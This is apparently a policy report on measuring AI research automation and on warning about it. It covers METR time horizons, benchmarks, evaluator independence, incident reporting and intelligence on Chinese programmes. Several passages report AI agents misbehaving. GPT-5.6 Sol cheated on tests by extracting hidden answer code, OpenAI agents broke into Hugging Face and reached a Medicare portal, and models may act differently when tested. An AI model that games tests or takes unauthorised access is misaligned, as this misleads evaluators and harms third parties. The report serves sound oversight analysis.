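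Time horizons appear to grow at very different speeds depending on which model the count starts from. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows the doubling time from each earlier model to Opus 4.6, using the central estimate and both ends of that interval.

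| Starting model | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | Opus 4.6 at 5 hours | Opus 4.6 at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.7 months | 5.6 months | 3.5 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 3.4 months | 4.8 months | 2.1 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.0 months | 8.1 months | 1.3 months |

The central estimates suggest that progress is speeding up. But uncertainty about a single model means that the trend over the shortest period could be anything from a dramatic acceleration to a marked slowdown. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real, and David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

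METR fits its own trends to many models, which reduces the noise, but the result still depends on the period chosen. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, still uses the long-run figure of about seven months in a report on automated AI research. Starting from 12-hour tasks, a year of growth leads to tasks of about 39 hours (one working week) at the seven-month rate, or about 206 hours (more than five working weeks) at the 89-day rate. A minister should hear both figures and the period each is based on.

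The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR's previous set of tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days for the same period since 2024. Adding new tasks changed METR's estimates for the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, to about three and a half hours.

### Above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the later set take 16 hours or more. With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage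 points. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable and reports only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

Longer tasks are expensive to build because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend weeks on them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could create enough such tasks to keep up with the models of late 2026. AI agents had already written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

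Cheating caused a different problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

The time horizon then depends on how evaluators score those attempts. The Decoder reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if they count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. That gap is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable, although it judged from its other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. More generally, models may behave differently when they are being tested.

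METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

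The models are improving even on judgment. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth adopting. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

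### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* how fast models were moving towards that point. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen that year from about 5 to 25 per cent. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10 to 25 per cent.

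The best models solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest tier when Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98 per cent on a corrected and slightly smaller version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. An agency that had chosen this benchmark as a ten-year indicator would have had to replace it after 14 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's way around the problem. It joins many benchmarks on one scale, much as an examination board compares pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

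score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Nobody measures C or D directly. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, which works because many models have taken several of the same tests.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a sharpness of 0.1, a model at 140 on the index scores 50 per cent, one at 150 scores 73 per cent, one at 160 scores 88 per cent and one at 170 scores 95 per cent. Each model is ten points above the last, but the gain in test score shrinks each time. The index can keep rising because harder benchmarks take over as easier ones saturate. However, its points have no natural unit, so a model at 160 is not "twice as capable" as one at 80.

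The best ECI score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. According to IFP, Epoch AI's data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. Newsroom America gives the same doubling time for METR's original chart.

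This agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are only partly independent because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own data. Both also rely on tasks with clear answers, so both could overstate progress on messier work.

### How much AI research is already automatic?

Only AI developers can observe AI doing their research, and they have begun to publish figures. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one such task in ten could arguably meet it.

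OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Four agents that each spend a day failing at the same problem would add four agent-workdays to the total.

Success rates are more informative. In a November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete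 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. The table treats the tasks in one group as lasting 2.8 hours and those in the other as lasting 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. It is based on a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points.

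| Success rate | Time horizon in March 2026 | Time horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two data points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80 per cent values lie well outside their range. Still, people may read the same data so differently because agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks, while the length of task that researchers can safely leave to them has hardly changed.

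Naam emphasises the agents' lack of reliability. Using more detailed data, he estimates an 80 per cent time horizon of about 16 minutes for real research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's tasks and the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since an expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster than the skilled newcomer METR would time. Researchers may also give the agents harder work as they improve, which would hold down the success rate. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a factor of 30 or 40.

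Another METR experiment supports Naam's caution. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. METR used as its test a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each one per cent gain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so people were better value above $3,300. The models were not the newest, and the contest entry they started from was already highly optimised.

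### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic announced in September that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Rating errors probably don't explain the whole rise, but nobody can convert the share of work led by AI into a rate of progress.

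METR tried to measure that speed directly. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and on 5 November they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

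On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company has not released, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that share very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

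The same chart can be read in other ways. dprkay (2026) redrew it several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data match a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Progress would still have accelerated, but the lasting increase in pace would be smaller. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

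These points help reconcile Anthropic's figures with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's index follows the best released model from any company, so one company can speed up without changing the index, and progress in unreleased models appears only after their release. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once the unreleased models were included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.) If he is right about what those models mean, Epoch AI's index should start rising faster as Anthropic releases them.

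The opinions of Anthropic's staff are weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers very little weight. In May METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. In METR's earlier trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools were speeding them up when the tools were slowing them down.

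Even a correct estimate of how much faster individuals work would not apply to the whole company. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that a large increase in code need not produce an equal increase in research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half eight times faster. The whole job then takes 0.56 of the time it used to (0.5 + 0.5/8), so it gets done only 1.8 times faster. Choosing experiments and waiting for results take up most of the remaining time.

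METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Who measures whom

The companies control much of the evidence that outsiders use to judge them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

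His argument is plausible, but it would also suit a company that wanted to hide weak evidence or protect a commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell whether either motive applies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, but readers cannot infer the direction of any bias from that, because rapid progress may both attract investors and alarm regulators.

METR's smaller evaluations have similar conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) worked without pay, had access to the model for ten business days, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before signing off on the final version. To its credit, METR discloses all this, but a critic would reasonably ask how often it can publish an unwelcome finding and still be invited back. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly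 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, still at the company's discretion, and contrasts this with the stricter independence of bank examiners.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, and it would not give GPT-5.6 Sol a headline score in June. OpenAI's success rates have had no comparable outside check, and an AI classifier decides whether the agents succeeded. Epoch AI can test released models itself, so it depends less on the companies' permission, but it sees the newest models late because it waits for their release.

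### Reading the indicators together

| Question | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Are models improving quickly at well-defined tasks? | METR's time horizons, the ECI, saturated benchmarks, OpenAI's success rates | Noise and cheating obscure the latest values |
| Has progress sped up in the past year? | METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic | No speed-up in Epoch AI's data to August |
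| Does AI research cause the speed-up? | METR's interviews, and its finding that compute does not explain it | Catching up, more spending, hidden evidence |
| Can AI do research without people? | Long, well-specified software projects | Low reliability on real work, weak judgment, frequent need for human help |

The indicators agree on the first question and conflict on the second. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI and METR are measuring different models over different periods. An American analyst who follows the rules on likelihood and confidence might write:

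Frontier models have almost certainly improved a great deal since October 2025 at software and research tasks with clear goals. Confidence is high, because several organisations using different methods have found the same thing. Anthropic is very likely improving its models faster than it did before October 2025. Confidence is moderate, because METR examined internal data that others cannot check. AI assistance is likely the main cause of this acceleration. Confidence is low, because Anthropic has withheld most of the strongest evidence and other causes could also explain the published data. There is a roughly even chance that the frontier as a whole has sped up in 2026. Confidence is low, because public indexes leave out unreleased models. It is very unlikely that any released model could now run a frontier research programme without people. Confidence is moderate, because the evidence comes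 from few companies and the models are changing quickly.

The analyst should judge whether Anthropic's speed-up is real separately from what caused it because, as in the Linda the bank teller problem, a claim about both is less likely to be true than a claim about the speed-up alone. She should also avoid using any of these judgments to predict a date for fully automated research, because a small change in the assumed doubling time, or a switch from 50 to 80 per cent reliability, can move that date by years.

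Nearly all these measurements also concern a few American companies. A minister who wants to know whether a rival state will automate AI research first can use them to see how far the known frontier has moved, but not how far the rival is behind it.

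## Learning about unreleased models and foreign programmes

Public evidence about AI has two large gaps. Companies use their newest models internally before outsiders can test them, and other states, above all China, run programmes that outsiders see only in part. Better collection can help in both cases because people inside the companies and programmes know the facts. An American agency can spy on a Chinese laboratory, but it mostly has to ask American companies for what they know.

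The wait before release matters most for automated AI research, because a company can use a model it never sells to build the next one. According to IFP, leading AI companies now use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve customers.

Unreleased models can also do damage. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents running on such a model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that relies on a company to report what its models do cannot find out before the company does.

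### Voluntary testing agreements

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Department of Commerce unit whose official name now refers to "Super Intelligence". It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions without safeguards, so testers can see what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the agreements also cover testing in classified settings by experts from several agencies. An intelligence agency could use this testing to put its own questions to a model.

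A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, or take part without disclosing everything. The 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that a company kept for its own researchers might therefore never become subject to testing. The agreements also left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing results.

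CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and two former officials said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. An intelligence analyst could manage without the publications if she still received the full results, but nobody outside government can check whether she does.

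### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified set of tests.
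2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

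The order does not authorise anyone to require a licence or approval before release. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that Trump nearly issued a version in May with a 90-day review, but pulled it over concerns that the wait would weaken American companies against China.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. The article also reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. DiMolfetta (2026) reported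 that the NSA wants access to "all" models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many frontier models the tests cover.

The NSA director also helps set the standard and then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch technical mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres take no money from AI developers but depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

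The order is of limited use for strategic warning because it concerns cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking could stay below the threshold, though such a model is perhaps unlikely, since both kinds of work depend heavily on writing code. The timing is a more serious problem, because the 30 days come just before a release to partners, and by then a company might have used the model in its own laboratory for months.

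The administration can also act without a company's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers could respond by joining the voluntary process to stay on good terms with the government, or by showing it as little as possible. An agency would have to watch for both responses, because a company that stops asking for assessments might have nothing new to show or might be hiding new work.

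### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can see its projects between model releases. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to this, and so does the "employee-like" access that Anthropic is giving METR staff. IFP also wants CAISI to place government staff in AI companies to observe major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk.

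An insider can notice changes that no outside test would find. An embedded evaluator with access to OpenAI's training schedules, for example, could have seen within days that the company was moving compute from Astra to other models in August. She might also learn that a team had stopped reviewing the code its agents wrote, which would be better evidence of automated research than most benchmark scores.

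The company still decides what the evaluator may see and publish, and she may come to share the assumptions of the people she works beside. If she comes from a nonprofit, confidentiality may also prevent her from telling the government what she learns, even if a model has completed a month-long research project alone. The company, the evaluator and the government could agree beforehand on a short list of findings that she must pass on to the government within two days. Government staff would not need that permission, though companies might show them less if they expected everything to reach the intelligence agencies.

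### Incident reports and the Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not become aware of this until August, so for about two months nobody could have reported it. The Australian government heard about it in September.

A legal deadline would shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use, according to IFP. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI became aware of the access, a report would have come in August or at the very start of September, about two months after it occurred. The report would also have gone to an American authority, which would then have had to tell Canberra.

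Existing rules require less. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but IFP finds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. In October the NSA, CISA and NIST (the standards agency that houses CAISI) issued ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation, including notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary.

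Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would be more useful for strategic warning. It would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate AI research. The government could then learn of a leap in capability before it harmed anyone, although lawyers and engineers could disagree at length over what "materially" means.

A government could also find incidents sooner by asking likely victims to report them. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in before OpenAI knew who was behind it. Hospitals, ministries and software companies could report unusual automated access to one office, which could compare the times and methods and ask AI developers to check their logs. This might have revealed the Medicare access in June, if someone at the portal had noticed it.

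### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff at AI companies may anticipate a change before any measurement shows it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI development. They claimed, among other things, that companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for this claim, so an analyst can learn from it that many insiders are worried, but not which observations worry them.

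An interviewer could ask about those observations, for example what a team finished last month that it could not have finished with the previous model, and who chose the experiments. These are better questions than "How much faster are you working?", which the programmers in METR's earlier trial got wrong. The answers would come from volunteers, who may own shares in the company or have quarrelled with it, and each would know only part of the work.

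Whistleblower laws protect some people who speak without permission. California's law covers an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and a federal bill from May 2025 would strengthen protection for reports on security flaws, illegality and dangers to the public. Both are poorly suited to an employee who has seen a model do something astonishing that is legal and has so far harmed nobody. An intelligence agency may need to hear about it two years before it matters to anyone else.

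### Finders, coordinators and defenders

All these routes could produce a report that reaches the wrong official, or nobody. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed a system to prevent this, modelled on the way security researchers report software flaws privately so that companies can fix them before criminals learn of them. It has three roles:

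- Finders discover a dangerous capability. They may be company staff, government testers, contractors or independent researchers.
- Coordinators receive the reports, judge their urgency and send them to the right people.
- Defenders act on them. They include AI companies and government agencies.

Suppose a contractor finds that an unreleased model can take over the software that runs power stations. She tells the coordinator, who checks the evidence and alerts the developer and the Department of Energy. The developer restricts the model while engineers repair the software. The public hears about it once the repair is in place and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw.

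Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted Congress to put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Developers of advanced models would have to report the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the office would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies at first. Each type of danger would have a working group under a lead agency, and the most severe threats would go to the president. Kraprayoon and colleagues based reporting on capabilities rather than incidents because a capability can be reported before any harm occurs.

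The proposal relied partly on reporting rules in an executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. Kraprayoon and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested substituting voluntary agreements with confidentiality guarantees. Executive Order 14409 has since provided for one piece of the design, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury that collects and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs. But the clearinghouse has no obvious place to send a report that a model can do a month of AI research, because such a report contains no flaw to repair.

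An intelligence agency should be among the recipients even when it has nothing to defend, because a capability that appears in an American laboratory is a reasonable guide to what a Chinese laboratory may have later. The agency can then start looking for signs of it there.

### What foreign programmes reveal

An agency can learn a good deal about a foreign programme without a spy inside it.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
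|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How much compute a country has bought openly | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Satellite images | Where data centres are, how large they are and how fast they are growing | Which chips are inside and who uses them |
| Power use | The most chips a site could be running | Whether they train models or serve customers |
| Publications | Methods, and sometimes a model's size and training data | Secret work, failures and full costs |
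| Hiring | New skills, new sites and changes of direction | Whether the work succeeds |
| Tests of released models | What those models can do | What the laboratory has held back |

Power use is most helpful for ruling out training runs that a site could not have carried out. Suppose a site draws 150 megawatts and each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The site can run at most 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A 15-megawatt site with the same chips would need 900 days, so it could hardly have completed that run alone. The analyst still would not know whether the larger site had trained anything.

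Each kind of evidence can correct another. For example, if a laboratory has advertised for specialists who can train a model across several data centres, an analyst should stop judging its training capacity by its largest data centre alone.

Records of chip sales can be badly misleading on their own. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China, but that the United States has access to only about ten times as much. China closes much of the gap with approved purchases, smuggled chips, chips that foreign factories may make for front companies, and cloud services. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips that it reached through cloud services in Thailand. If that is right, an analyst who studied every data centre in China could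 still have missed the one where Kimi K3 was trained.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Tests of released models give the most direct comparison. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. The American models did better overall, with especially wide gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's models are open, so anyone with enough compute can run the comparison again. Sceptics might want to, since CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry and could have chosen tests that favour American models.

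The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that, according to outside data, open models were about four to eight months behind closed ones. This measures China's position only indirectly, though Chinese companies make many of the best open models. IFP estimates that Chinese and open models are around eight months behind. It also estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, so an eight-month lag would make the American frontier about three times as capable on that measure (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

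These figures compare models that companies have released, and the distance between laboratories may differ:

laboratory gap = released gap + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If the best American developer holds a model back for four months before release and its Chinese rival holds one back for two, an eight-month gap between their public releases means a ten-month gap between their laboratories. If the Chinese developer instead holds its best model back for a year, there is no gap between the laboratories. Agencies can estimate the American delay by asking companies, but they need secret sources to estimate the Chinese one.

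The lag also does not show how China keeps up. Some Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as adversarial distillation. IFP cites a US industry estimate that stopping it could add about seven months to the American lead. The companies behind such estimates would benefit from protection, but how China keeps up still matters to the minister who wants to know whether a rival will automate AI research first, because a laboratory that mostly copies can stay close behind and still be unable to take the lead.

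### The misreading of DeepSeek

Many outsiders misjudged DeepSeek twice within a few weeks. Before January 2025 they assumed that export controls would keep Chinese laboratories well behind. Then DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American one on several tests, and many of the same people concluded that R1 had cost almost nothing to make. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

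The low figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. The company counted 2.788 million chip-hours and priced them at $2 each, which gives about $5.6 million. It stated that this covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the cost of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at well over $1 billion.

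An analyst could have checked the claim with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only 21 months earlier, so the reduction corresponds to efficiency nearly tripling each year. V3 was the better model, so the true rate was somewhat higher. That was impressive, but it did not mean that compute no longer mattered.

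The publication was accurate, but readers misinterpreted it. An agency's analyst could make the same mistake with a secret source by taking the cost of one training run for the cost of the whole programme.

### The Institute for Progress's proposals

In August 2026 IFP made two recommendations for closing the foreign gap. One would have the NSA, the CIA and the FBI devote intelligence collection to Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and chip companies, and to laboratories' computer systems and the firms that service them. Staff from the agencies would work in one place under common leadership, combining human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence (defeating other states' spies).

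Analysts of Chinese technology across the intelligence agencies would see all the raw reports from these targets. They would use the reports to warn senior leaders when Chinese AI poses an imminent risk, when someone is evading export controls, or when China is breaking its commitments on managing risk. The agencies would also hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect. IFP wants the White House to order all this in a classified memorandum.

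Under the proposal, the three agencies would also track foreign espionage against American AI companies and help the companies monitor their software, separate sensitive information and mislead intruders, including AI agents sent to steal secrets. Tracking espionage could also improve warning, because the secrets a rival tries to steal are a clue to what it has been unable to build.

Shared access would address the failure of September 1949, when nobody told the CIA's analysts about the Soviet test. Private specialists could prevent errors like the one about DeepSeek's costs. But a report from inside a small laboratory may identify its source to anyone who reads the original, and every additional reader increases the danger to that person. The agencies could reduce this danger by giving most analysts a version without identifying details, though those analysts would lose some of the context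 that makes raw reports valuable.

IFP's other recommendation is that the agencies find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for, without relying on their cooperation. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. This would mainly support a future agreement to limit dangerous AI research. Inspectors can check only the data centres that a state has declared, so someone else has to look for the rest. IFP compares this with the way American agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

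Chips are harder to account for than the comparison suggests. Suppose a country has acquired a million AI chips, give or take 10 per cent, and analysts have located 800,000. Between 100,000 and 300,000 chips would then be missing. Even 100,000 would fill the 150-megawatt site described above, and analysts could not tell from the estimate whether the missing chips were in a secret data centre or in warehouses. Better sales records would narrow the range, which is why IFP separately proposes a registry of American chips.

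### Efficient algorithms and scattered computing

A serious objection to compute tracking is that developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability. IFP itself says that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Those 1,000 chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, too little for a satellite analyst to tell the site from an ordinary server room. At the slower rate that DeepSeek's figures imply, the same model would still need about 13,000 chips and 19 megawatts after two years. An agency's ability to watch for a fixed capability therefore depends on how fast training efficiency is rising, which nobody knows well.

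The objection has less force when the question is who leads. The largest developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they use the compute they save to train stronger models. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute can match last year's best models cheaply, but it will struggle to lead this year unless it has found methods its rival lacks. Compute tracking can therefore help an agency judge which states could plausibly lead, even after it stops being a reliable way to tell which states have older, dangerous capabilities.

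Developers can also spread their chips across many smaller sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw about 7.5 megawatts per site, and none would attract much attention. Training a single model this way is harder because the chips must constantly exchange results, and long distances slow the exchange. The developer still needs at least as many chips in total, so sales records and cloud accounts can still reveal a programme that satellites miss.

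Automated AI research is easier to spread across many sites than training is. Thousands of copies of a finished model could write code and run small experiments in separate buildings, or in rented data centres in several countries, with little traffic between them. An agency trying to answer the minister's question would probably learn more from one well-placed engineer than from a complete map of the rival's data centres.

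## Turning scenarios and measurements into warning

A scenario gives an intelligence agency something to look for, and monitoring gives it current evidence. To turn these into warning, analysts also need rules for changing their judgment and an official who will act on it. They could join the two methods in five steps:

1. List what would have to happen before the final event in the scenario. Anything that defenders can observe but not control can become a flag.
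2. Give each flag a source of data, a threshold and a date.
3. Estimate how likely the flag is if the threat is real, and how likely it is if there is no threat. Revise the probability of the threat when the flag appears or its date passes.
4. Name the official who must hear about it, the decision that official would take, and how long the decision would take to carry out.
5. Revise the scenario when flags appear late, in an unexpected order or for harmless reasons.

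In Ana's story, her Portuguese water company comes under attack in 2036 after a rival state automates its AI research. One flag is that the rival's largest state laboratory doubles its computing capacity within 12 months while cutting its research staff by a third. Analysts could estimate computing capacity from chip sales and power use, and staff numbers from job advertisements and professional profiles. They might expect the flag by the end of 2031.

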